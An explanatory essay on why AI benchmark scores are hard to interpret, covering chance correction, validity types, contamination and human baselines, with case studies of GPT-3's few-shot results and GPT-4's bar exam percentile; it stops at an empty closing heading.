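# How hard it is to judge whether an AI benchmark measures impressive capability

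## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, in recent years mostly large language models. These are programs that learn from a huge body of text how to continue a piece of text, and as a result can answer questions and write computer code. Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new model, and much of what the public hears about progress in AI comes from these tables.

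Readers tend to conclude from a high score either that the system is intelligent or that it can do work people would pay for. The score alone establishes neither, though either may well be true of a particular system. Even conclusive evidence about a system's intelligence can leave it unclear whether the system can do paid work.

### From tasks to a single number

Suppose some researchers want to know how good language models are at bookkeeping. They write 200 questions, each with four possible answers, and call the set Ledger-200. One question describes a shop that pays for a year's insurance in January, and asks how much of the cost belongs in the accounts for March. A script sends the questions to a model one at a time and asks for a letter from A to D. A second script looks for the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. The model gets 140 of the 200 right, so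 the researchers report a score of 70%.

Even in this simple set-up, the score can change without any change in the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running such tests, opens with a model that seems unable to solve a task because a limit on answer length stops it before it finishes. If that happens on 20 questions the model would have got right, it loses ten points. The rule for finding the letter matters too, since two rules can give different marks to identical text. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for the prompts, tools, software and computing time they use to try to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also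 mentions the opposite danger, that evaluators tune their set-up to one test until the result no longer reflects ordinary use.

Some of the 140 correct answers are luck. A model that picks letters at random gets about 50 of the 200 right, or 25%. The usual correction puts chance at zero and the maximum at 100%:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

For the bookkeeping test, that gives (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 45 / 75 = 60%. A model that knew 120 of the 200 answers (60%) and guessed blindly at the other 80 would get about 20 more right by luck, for a total of 140, or 70%. Real models can also rule out two options and then guess, so 60% is a rough correction, not a count of what the model knows. The correction is most useful for comparing different kinds of tests. A score of 70% drops to 40% on true-or-false questions but hardly changes on questions with no options to choose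 from.

The maximum score also needs careful interpretation. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of the 200 questions, a flawless bookkeeper scores 95%, and a model that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Researchers call that 95% level the noise ceiling, and above it the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between systems.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions. Almost everyone who reads the Ledger-200 score wants to know the generalized accuracy. As an estimate of that, a score s on n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 70% on 200 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95%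 interval therefore runs from roughly 64% to 76%, and a rival model that scores 73% may be no better.

### Intelligence and paid work need different evidence

An Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), begins with the complaint that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' terms for the difference between the two.

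Intelligence and "understanding of accounts" are both constructs, abstract qualities that nobody can measure directly. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence of the ability its makers say it measures. A model could get 140 questions right, and so score 70%, because it understands accounts, because it remembers passages from textbooks, or because the question-writers often made the right option the longest. Researchers have to run further experiments to separate these explanations, such as rewording the questions or changing the figures.

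Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, is one threat to construct validity. For example, half of the Ledger-200 questions might come from a website for accountancy students, answers included, and the model might have memorized all 100. If it gets 40 of the other 100 right, its total is still 140, or 70%, but its score on unfamiliar questions is 40%, which rescales to 20%.

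Inferring from a Ledger-200 score that a model can do paid bookkeeping raises other problems. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in a test cover what the ability or the job involves. Models taking Ledger-200 choose between four options, which is not what bookkeepers are paid to do, and the test has no missing invoices, illegible receipts or owners who mix up private and business spending. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as success at a job. To check this for Ledger-200, someone would have to give several models the real books of some small firms, have an accountant check the results, and see whether the models with higher scores made fewer mistakes. If they did, the test would be useful to an employer even if nobody could say what ability it measured.

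A machine can be worth paying for without being intelligent. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) argues that accuracy at arithmetic is decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but very poor evidence that it is intelligent. It's less clear how far current models' scores distinguish the two. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined whether four benchmarks that imitate professional work measure anything beyond general test-taking. An analysis of which scores rise and fall together found that they don't, while an analysis of which scores predict which others found that they do, with qualifications. Neither analysis included outcomes from actual jobs.

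A reader also needs something to compare 70% with, such as a human baseline, which is the performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Working bookkeepers with their reference books open might average 90% on Ledger-200, while first-year students in a hurry might average 55%. Whether the model is above "human level" would then depend on which group the researchers tested.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly saturated. Their index depends on how tightly the top five models' scores cluster relative to the expected error, so it can also flag a benchmark on which all five have mediocre scores. They point out that saturation can be good news, since on a valid test it means that models have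 mastered the task.

### Why a person's score supports more than a machine's

An employer can infer a good deal about a job applicant who also gets 140 questions right. Nearly everyone who sits a bookkeeping exam can read a crumpled receipt, notice that the same invoice has arrived twice, remember what the owner said last week, and pick up the phone when a figure makes no sense. Examiners don't test these skills because nearly all candidates have them. The employer learns from the result whether the applicant knows bookkeeping, which was the only thing in doubt. The employer can't assume the other skills in a model, which may have some of them and lack others. The model may also do things no applicant can, such as read ten thousand invoices overnight, and the exam doesn't test for those either.

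Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may well show a number, but if it shows zero nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Their formal version of the point starts from a standard model in psychology:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's result on question i, ξ is the underlying ability, λᵢ is how strongly the question depends on that ability, αᵢ is a constant for the question and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate these quantities from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. The score can be interpreted the same way in another group only if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. This property is called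 measurement invariance. Researchers can test for it, and Sühr and colleagues object that people interpret models' scores as signs of intelligence without doing so.

There is some evidence that different questions are hard for models and for people. NIST estimated how hard each question in a set of graduate-level science questions was for 22 language models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the question-writers' difficulty labels. NIST concedes that the labels may be poor even for people. But if different questions are hard for models and for people, a model and a student with the same score probably differ in most other abilities.

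The main defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models even if most of the above is true and the absolute scores are unreliable. Sühr and colleagues attribute this argument to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed a lot, but their order stayed the same. That is a real achievement, and a ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models. It doesn't help much in judging whether either model is good enough for the job. Sühr and colleagues add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out comparisons with people and, it seems, many comparisons between rival companies' products.

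### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the University of Oxford, is the fullest count of how often benchmark builders supply evidence of validity. The study started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a long questionnaire about what the benchmark's builders wanted to measure, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what they claimed.

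According to the reviewers, 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. Around half of the definitions were contested, such as those of "reasoning" and "harmlessness". (The main text gives 47.8%, but the appendix lists 225 contested and 203 agreed definitions, which is slightly more than half.) Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, a lead like the rival model's 73% against 70% on Ledger-200 could be taken as a win even if it were due to chance.

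The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many benchmarks reuse material. In its results section, 42.6% of benchmarks take data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% take it from human exams and other existing sources, but its recommendations give 38.2% for benchmarks and exams together. Both can't be right, though the share is around two in five or higher either way. Reuse raises the risk of contamination and can also subtly distort a test's content. For example, examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy when people sit a mathematics exam without a calculator, so a model's score on that exam doesn't show how well it handles large numbers.

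About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. According to the review, 31.2% of benchmarks came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but most of these qualified because the reviewers judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers, about one in twenty, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. This last figure, given in the appendix, is the most relevant to paid work.

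Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and Bean and colleagues corrected their rate of agreement for chance with the same formula that turns 70% into 60%. The reviewers agreed 53.66% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines what it measures. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so the corrected figure is (53.66 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 7%. This is barely better than chance, so the 78.2% deserves little weight. Corrected agreement was higher on the source of the tasks (56%) and on realistic comparisons (45%), and it averaged 52% over all 30 questions. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it counts a benchmark nobody uses the same as one the whole industry follows.

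### Matching the claim to the evidence

A benchmark with gaps like these can still support some conclusions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for working out which ones. It quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, the same score can be valid evidence for one claim but not for another.

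The first step in the procedure is to identify what the claim is about. This may be a criterion, which is something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the exercises in a certain textbook, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The second step is to ask whether the benchmark measured that criterion or construct. If it measured something else, the last step is to ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct ("it does well on olympiad problems, so it can reason mathematically, so it can do the textbook exercises").

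The answers determine what evidence the claim needs. Every claim needs evidence of content validity and of external validity, which is whether the result holds in other settings and formats. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, criterion validity matters most. If it is about a construct or relies on one, researchers have to show that the parts of the test relate to each other as a theory of the ability would predict, that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and that scores don't simply follow measures of something else, such as memory. Finally, someone should examine what happens when people act on the score. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models count as a systemic risk.

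Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to the same kind of graduate-level science questions that NIST used. The claim that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions is reasonably well supported, because experts wrote the questions and the score measures the model's accuracy on them. For the claim that a model can answer scientific questions in general, they find no evidence that the score predicts results on, say, real graduate exams. For the claim that it can reason in general, they find that nobody has separated reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorised facts.

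Their simplest example is weaker than they suggest. They think success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems makes it reasonable to expect success on linear algebra exercises, because the olympiad often involves such techniques, but its problems are meant to need no university mathematics. The claim may still be true of a given model, but even an inference between similar kinds of mathematics needs checking, which is easy to do by giving the model the exercises.

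For Ledger-200, the claim that the model would get about 70% on similar multiple-choice questions requires little more than a fair sample of questions and a search for leaked answers. "It would pass a bookkeeping exam" predicts a different measurable result, so the relevant evidence is how models with known Ledger-200 scores have done on such exams. "It understands accounts" requires the full set of evidence for a construct. "It is intelligent" also requires an account of how bookkeeping relates to intelligence, and no such account exists for machines. "It can keep a shop's books" is a larger inference from the score than it sounds, but it can be tested directly by giving the model a shop's books for a quarter and paying an accountant to check the result.

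## GPT-3 in 2020: how much its few-shot scores showed

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Its scores set off an unusually detailed public argument. Participants mostly accepted the scores but disagreed about whether they were impressive.

### The tests and the scores

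At the time, researchers got good scores mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well models could do without it. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text and gave them more than forty tests under three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The models' parameters stayed fixed during testing, so anything a model picked up from the examples was lost when the prompt ended.

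Few-shot prompting needs nothing but text. One task was to strip stray characters out of a word. A short prompt for it might look like this (Brown and colleagues used 100 examples, not three):

```
b.r-i/d!g e = bridge
g!a.r/d e-n = garden
m-a.r k/e!t = market
w/i.n!t-e r =
```

The correct continuation is "winter". GPT-3 answered questions like this correctly 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Text like this is presumably rare on the internet, so the rise suggests that the model was learning the task from the prompt, though Brown and colleagues couldn't confirm that its training data had nothing similar.

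Most of the other tests already existed, so OpenAI could compare GPT-3 with systems that other researchers had built or fine-tuned for those tests. All scores here are out of 100.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
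| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible ending | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| DROP | Read a passage and calculate from it | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |

The trivia result is better than it looks, because the earlier system could look things up and GPT-3 had to answer from memory. On SuperGLUE, then the standard benchmark for language models, GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task and scored slightly higher than BERT-Large, a Google model that reached 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 still scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned system.

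GPT-3's scores varied widely across the SuperGLUE tasks, which the average doesn't show. It scored 92.0 on choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, but 49.4 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both tasks offer two options, so random guessing would score about 50. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score, GPT-3 got 84% on the first task and slightly below zero on the second.

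Even the good results were hard to interpret. GPT-3 set a record of 82.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but Brown and colleagues marked the score as doubtful because some of the test's source material was in the training data. They also noticed informally that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On 374 analogy questions from the old SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65%, against an average of 57% for college applicants. People would expect an applicant who beat that average to be able to tell whether a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences, but GPT-3 did no better than chance at this.

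### The case that the results were unimpressive

Almost immediately, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and machine-learning practitioner, published a critique called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2, the previous model, was remarkable because it had shown what happens when you make this kind of network much bigger, but that GPT-3 only repeated the point with an even bigger network.

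The paper's main claim was about learning from examples, and nostalgebraist found surprisingly little evidence for it. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but nostalgebraist thought the curve looked "pretty flat" after that. Brown and colleagues describe the same curve as a steady improvement. The effect of examples varied a great deal between individual tests. More examples didn't help on the school science questions, but they raised GPT-3's score from 14% to 42% on another set of factual questions, and its score on the word-cleaning task rose even more.

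The arithmetic tests were odder, because Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt before each new one, and no one who can add needs 50 examples of addition. Nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, the examples should hardly matter, and the test was a poor demonstration of learning from a prompt. The examples would matter if the model was using them to work out what "+" meant, as it might for an invented operation. But that would be a kind of general reasoning ability, which would be astonishing in a language model, and the researchers had not claimed it. Nostalgebraist later suggested trying made-up arithmetics, in which the symbols have non-standard meanings, and these would help to settle whether the model was learning from the examples.

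*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports detailed results that don't fit neatly with either explanation. GPT-3's accuracy at two-digit addition was 76.9% with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50. This suggests that the model could already add and only needed an example to identify the task. But its accuracy at three-digit addition rose from 65.5% with one example to 80.4% with 50. Perhaps the model was less reliable at longer sums and the extra examples helped it add them correctly. It was probably not repeating memorized answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and its mistakes included failing to carry a one.

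A deeper complaint from nostalgebraist was that the researchers seemed to care about benchmark scores for their own sake. The complaint invoked Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2's scores had been a half-comic way to show off a model that understood language in general, like an artist painting with the wrong hand. Nostalgebraist also thought a more interesting experiment got little attention. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and asked for a sentence using each. The researchers stopped after five sentences, all more or less plausible, though they ran thousands of questions on duller tasks.

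### Two replies: the trend, and what users saw

In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that OpenAI had now confirmed what the work on GPT-2 implied, that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew. On this view, GPT-3's 71.8 on SuperGLUE matters less than the steady rise in scores as the models got bigger. A design that produces mediocre results today but keeps improving may be more important than a model that holds the record.

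In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist objected that many of the individual curves had flattened well short of the fine-tuned systems. Another commenter replied that scores on several tasks had stayed flat as the models grew, then jumped at or near the largest size, so a flat stretch need not be a limit. Nostalgebraist thought those jumps looked like noise. Each was right about some of the tasks. One SuperGLUE task has fewer than 60 questions in the set used for these curves, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about six points, and a jump there may well be noise. But each arithmetic test had 2,000 questions. The second-largest model got about half of the two-digit additions right and the largest got all of them, which can't be chance.

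Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the benchmarks had largely missed what was new, because GPT-3's scores on tests like LAMBADA or WinoGrande would not lead anyone to expect the poems, parodies and mostly working programming tutorials that people were getting out of it. Gwern also thought that bad prompts had lowered the scores, as had the way the model splits text into chunks, which obscures the digits of a number. Some evidence supports the point about prompts. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings of the word-meaning task without success, but according to a comment under nostalgebraist's post, a user later closed half the gap by writing a better prompt. If so, the score of 49.4 was partly due to poor prompting.

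Gwern's evidence is limited because it consists of samples, many chosen by an enthusiast, with no record of how often the model produced rubbish. Brown and colleagues did measure something similar, by asking about 80 Americans to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time.

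On this point, nostalgebraist agreed with Gwern more than the post's title suggests. Nostalgebraist had been more impressed by what they saw while generating text with the much smaller GPT-2 than by any of GPT-3's few-shot scores. Nostalgebraist later stood by most of the critique but withdrew some of it, conceding that it had been worth finding out what happens at the larger scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". Nostalgebraist had also assumed that obviously nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, but OpenAI had been serious about prompting as a practical way to use a model.

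### Why it is hard to tell how impressive a benchmark is

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) tried to predict how larger models would do on the same tests, and also considered what good scores would mean. Finnveden warned that "it's really hard to tell how impressive a benchmark is." When we look at a question, we can at most tell how we would solve it ourselves, and we are not fully aware even of that. Models often pass a test surprisingly early, before they can reason the way we do, because the questions contain statistical regularities that nobody had noticed.

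Suchin Gururangan and colleagues documented a good example in 2018, which Brown and colleagues cite as a reason to be wary of fine-tuning. In a language-inference test, the model is given two sentences and must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. To build one large set of these questions, researchers had shown crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to deny something in the caption, such as writing "Nobody is playing music" when the caption describes a man playing a guitar. As a result, words like "nobody" became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on only the second sentence, so it couldn't compare that sentence with the first. It was right 67%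 of the time, while always giving the most common answer would score about 34%.

A fine-tuned model can therefore score highly on such a test with very little logic, so Finnveden would not have been very impressed by one that reached human performance on any single benchmark. Benchmark-builders had begun to keep only the questions that an existing model got wrong. This makes tests harder, but Finnveden thought it also made their connection to useful work or human-like reasoning less clear.

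Finnveden would have been much more impressed by a single model that reached human performance on almost all of the tests with no more than 100 examples of each in its prompt. One reason was that GPT-3 already seemed more capable than its scores, so it probably wasn't relying on narrow tricks. Shortcuts are also hard to find in so few examples. Half a million fine-tuning sentence pairs will contain "nobody" often enough for a model to learn which answer it goes with, but a prompt with 32 pairs may not contain the word at all. Finally, a model that could learn all these tasks from 100 examples could probably learn many others, including some that people would pay for, and then it would hardly matter how it did them.

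## Law and medical exams: which people to compare with, and what a pass implies

Brown and colleagues mostly compared GPT-3 with other software, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it compared the model with people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results on 34 exams and coding tests, from school history papers to a sommelier's certificate. The bar exam result attracted the most attention. Law graduates in the United States normally have to pass this exam before they can practise. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

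### How 298 points became the 90th percentile

Candidates for the Uniform Bar Exam, the version OpenAI used, spend six hours on 200 multiple-choice questions and another six on written work. The written half has six essays on points of law and two practical tasks that come with all the necessary documents. Each half is worth up to 200 points. GPT-4 got about 76% of the multiple-choice questions right, which converts to 158 points, and its written work earned 140, for a total of 298. The usual pass mark is 270.

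A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so a score of 298 has no percentile until somebody picks a group. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the one it reported. The closest thing to a source that Martínez (2024) found for *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* was a footnote by Katz, Bommarito and Gao, who were part of the team that ran the simulated exam. They had consulted a percentile chart "generally available online". The best-known such charts come from Illinois, and in the one for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

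February candidates are an odd comparison group because most of them failed the exam the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the February chart is about 264, which is below the usual pass mark, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would fall in three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
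|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, since nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores. Martínez started from their average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam, and assumed that the scores follow a bell curve. He got the width of the curve from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

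σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the share of candidates who fail. His results imply a σ of about 35 points. On that curve, 62 of every 100 first-timers score below 298 and 31 score below 270. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, he removed the 31 who didn't. That leaves 69 people, of whom 31 scored lower than GPT-4, and 31/69 is 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, but in his own conversion table that belongs to a score of 300.)

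The percentiles for written work are the least reliable. Martínez got the 15th percentile by leaving out everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But some of them pass by doing well on the multiple-choice half, so the 15th percentile is probably a little too low.

The 140 points given to GPT-4's essays may be too generous. Official graders follow a detailed guide and first practise on 30 essays until they agree. The lawyers on Katz's team had no such guide. They compared the essays with published examples of successful answers from Maryland, whose exact marks are unknown, and they knew that they were grading GPT-4. They did give blinded samples to other lawyers, who marked them the same or higher. According to Martínez, a mark nine points lower would put the essays at the 24th percentile of people taking the exam for the first time. GPT-4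 would still have passed the exam by 19 points.

The multiple-choice score held up much better. Martínez ran that half 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, against 75.7% in the original. With other prompts, it scored 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer the question and 79.5% when he added worked examples with explanations. Among first-timers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The choice of prompt therefore changed the percentile on this half more than comparing GPT-4 with first-timers instead of February candidates, which lowered the result from the 95th percentile to the 79th.

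According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion. In a talk reported in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argued that GPT-4 is most fairly compared with first-timers, or with people who passed if the point is to compare it with actual lawyers. It's hard to think of a claim for which the February candidates would be the right group. But Martínez himself points out a problem with the 45th percentile, GPT-4's rank among those who passed. Candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so that rank partly reflects who prepared more than they needed to. The most solid results are that GPT-4 passed comfortably and that GPT-3.5, at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, failed by a wide margin.

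### Choosing the people

The bar exam at least has thousands of candidates who badly want to do well. The builders of most benchmarks have to recruit people, pay them and set their working conditions, and each of these decisions can change the baseline. People paid the same fee whatever they answer will probably try less hard than people whose careers depend on the result. Someone with two minutes and no reference books will usually do worse than the same person with an hour and a search engine. Testing only a few people also makes the baseline less precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of ten people has a standard error of 15/√10, or almost five points.

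Researchers then have to combine the answers. Suppose three experts each get 65% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 65%. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which happens on 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72% of the questions. If a question counts as correct when any one of them gets it right, the human score is 1 − 0.35³ = 96%. Real experts tend to miss the same questions, so the differences would be smaller, but a model that scores 70% could still be above or below "human level" depending on which of these scores the researchers report.

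*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes two human baselines for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on average. Each question has four options, so rescaling the scores to put chance at zero gives 53% and 12%. The commentary blog From the New World describes the "non-experts" as PhD candidates in other subjects with an incentive to do well. A model that scored 50% would far outperform these highly educated people with internet access but fall well short of an expert, so its makers and its critics could each truthfully cite a different comparison.

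Accounts differ on what the experts' higher figure, 74%, leaves out. In *Sanity Checks*, it excludes questions that the experts later judged to be flawed. From the New World attributes many of the experts' errors to their own mistakes on very hard questions. The 74% figure is the fairer baseline if the questions were flawed, but if the experts made mistakes, it leaves out errors that would count against a model.

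Many AI developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset made up of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The 65% baseline doesn't apply to this subset. The expert checkers scored 100% on it because of how the questions were selected, and new experts would presumably score lower, since some of the original correct answers were lucky. The selection also makes the non-experts' score artificially low, so a fair baseline for Diamond requires testing new people from both groups.

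A reader can only make adjustments like these if the researchers describe what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. It also requires researchers to justify summarizing the human scores with anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model.

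Few benchmark papers meet this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that combine images and text and found that 49 reported a human baseline, but only one of the 49 stated a time limit. These gaps also matter for benchmarks that use people's completion times as the baseline or recruit panels to solve puzzles. Where annotators disagree about the answers, a perfect human score may be impossible.

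### From passing an exam to doing the job

GPT-4's pass on the bar exam doesn't prove that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans", whichever group of humans it is compared with. Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release about the study by Katz and colleagues, made that claim the day after GPT-4's release.

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first considered contamination, the problem of test questions appearing in a model's training data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. When they gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, it regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. OpenAI's own Codeforces score came from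 recent problems and was very low, so memory hadn't inflated it. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that OpenAI could have kept leaked questions out of most of the other exams. OpenAI's check searched the training data for three random 50-character snippets of each question, so it would miss a question that appeared there with different names and numbers.

It's less clear whether contamination affected the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that the testers had used a fresh exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a legal scholar's critique of language models in law, assumes that GPT-4 had probably seen all earlier bar questions and their answers. According to Martínez, he and Katz's team both used official questions released by the exam's authors, and he bought his from an authorized reseller. Questions behind a paywall are less likely than free ones to end up in training data, but they still could.

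Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasize subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and underemphasize practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard way. This would apply even to a fresh exam. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote. Any two bar questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so practice on one exam can raise a model's score on the next without making it more useful. Martínez adds that the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state. People also have to take it without reference material, while GPT-4 had absorbed much of that material during training.

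These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4 could practise law, but the exam results are still informative. OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 specifically for any of the exams. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that law graduates typically spend weeks or months preparing for the bar, and that about one in five still fail at the first attempt. The paper tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half and found that fine-tuning it on bar questions didn't help. It also predicted that a language model would pass that half in the near future, and one did about three months later.

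The breadth of the results is the best evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on a trick specific to one test. Finnveden had said that a single model matching people on almost every benchmark would be impressive, and GPT-4 came much closer to that than GPT-3. With several examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the ARC school science questions, compared with GPT-3's 51.5%, and 80.9 on DROP, a test of reading and calculation, compared with 36.5. It also did well on exams in biology, economics, history and wine theory. From these results alone, one could reasonably have predicted that people in many occupations would find GPT-4 useful for something.

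The full list of exams also includes some poor results. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, but only the 54th on the writing part. On an English literature exam for American high-school students, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. GPT-3.5 had the same scores in both writing and literature, which makes GPT-4's large improvement on the bar exam essays look a little suspicious.

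GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, but 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils. The contest has 25 questions, each with five options and worth six points, so guessing at random earns 30 points on average. Few teenagers who get 700 on the SAT would score that low. People with good exam results usually have other skills that go with them, but an employer who assumed the same of GPT-4 would have been badly wrong.

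Narayanan and Kapoor recommended studying professionals who use AI tools in their actual work. They called the idea that ChatGPT can replace professionals far-fetched, and pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 census, elevator operator. Even if the exams' weaknesses make a pass poor evidence that a model can do a job, they don't show that it can't.

### Medical advice with real users

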